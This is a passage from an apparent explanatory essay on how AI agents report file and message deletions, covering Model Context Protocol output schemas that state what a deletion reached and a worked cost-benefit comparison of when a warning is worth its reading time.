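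Tool builders don't have to wait for a new standard to state the scope in results. The release of November 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025), lets a tool declare an output schema, which is a fixed list of fields that its results will contain. A server that declares one must follow it. A result for case A might look like this:

```
{
  "action": "removed_from_user_list",
  "removed_for": ["user"],
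  "still_open_to": ["Ines", "Ben", "Carla", "Dev", "Ewa"],
  "can_delete_for_everyone": ["Ines"],
  "copies_checked": false,
  "checked_at": "2026-10-07T14:05Z"
}
```

The agent could write the accurate report in case A from this result alone. Without the "copies_checked" field, a model might take the result as evidence that there are no copies. The time matters because Ines could share the file with someone else an hour later.

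To fill in these fields, the tool must check the object again after the deletion. It is better to build this check into the tool than to rely on the model to make a second call. The tool can read the sharing list before deleting the file and try to open the file afterwards. Only the company that runs the service can check every member's copy, so an outside developer's tool must leave a field empty or mark it "unknown" when the service doesn't provide that information.

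Limits that never vary can go in the tool's description, which the model sees before it chooses a tool. The specification has similar advice for tools that create temporary objects, such as a shopping basket: their descriptions should state how long the object lasts. For Drive, the description could state that other people can open a file for up to 30 days after its owner puts it in the trash. The Model Context Protocol project is also considering wider changes. A 2026 list of proposals on its site includes a draft for checks before a tool runs and the question of whether tool responses should carry their own labels.

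### A typo and a leaked password

Warnings can alarm people over trivial deletions. A user who deletes a misspelled "See you tommorow" from a group chat doesn't want to hear about backups and screenshots.

The agent can decide whether to add a warning by weighing the time it takes to read against the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning takes three seconds to read, and that one user in 100 would act on a warning about her typo and save a minute. The warning then saves 0.6 seconds on average, less than the time it takes to read, so the agent can leave it out and write, "Deleted for everyone." It should keep "for everyone" because those two words take almost no time to read and show which kind of deletion it used.

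Now suppose she has pasted the password to a customer database into a channel with 40 members. Half of users in her position wouldn't think to change the password, and one unchanged password in 50 leads to a break-in that takes 20 hours to clean up. If everyone who reads the warning heeds it, the average saving is:

0.5 × 0.02 × 20 hours = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes

The agent should put the warning first: "Change the database password now, because people may have seen it before I deleted the message. I don't know who read it." This report is longer than the one about the typo, but it doesn't need to list every place a copy might survive, because changing the password makes every copy useless. A medical detail can't be changed, so in case B the agent has to tell the user who may have read it.

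High stakes are not always obvious from the content. If the typo was "3 pm" for a meeting at 2 pm, anyone who read the message will arrive an hour late unless someone tells them. The agent would then do better to write, "Deleted for everyone, but two people had already read the wrong time." As with the deletion preferences, the agent should not judge by sensitivity alone but also consider what readers might do with the content.

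When an agent deletes many things at once, it can report the ordinary ones together and list the exceptions separately. After clearing 214 old emails, it might write, "I moved 214 emails to the trash. One was the salary table you sent to the project team, and they still have their copies."

Checking for exceptions takes time, and the agent can skip it when little is at stake, provided it makes no claim that depends on the check. Checking can also expose other people's activity. In case A, the user might see from a file log that Ewa has never opened a spreadsheet she was supposed to be working on, which Ewa may want to keep private. The agent can avoid this by asking all five people to delete any copies, since it doesn't need to know who made one. In case B, the user needs the three names from the read receipts because she has to talk to those people. If the message had been a joke she regretted,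 the agent would only need to tell her that three people had already read it.
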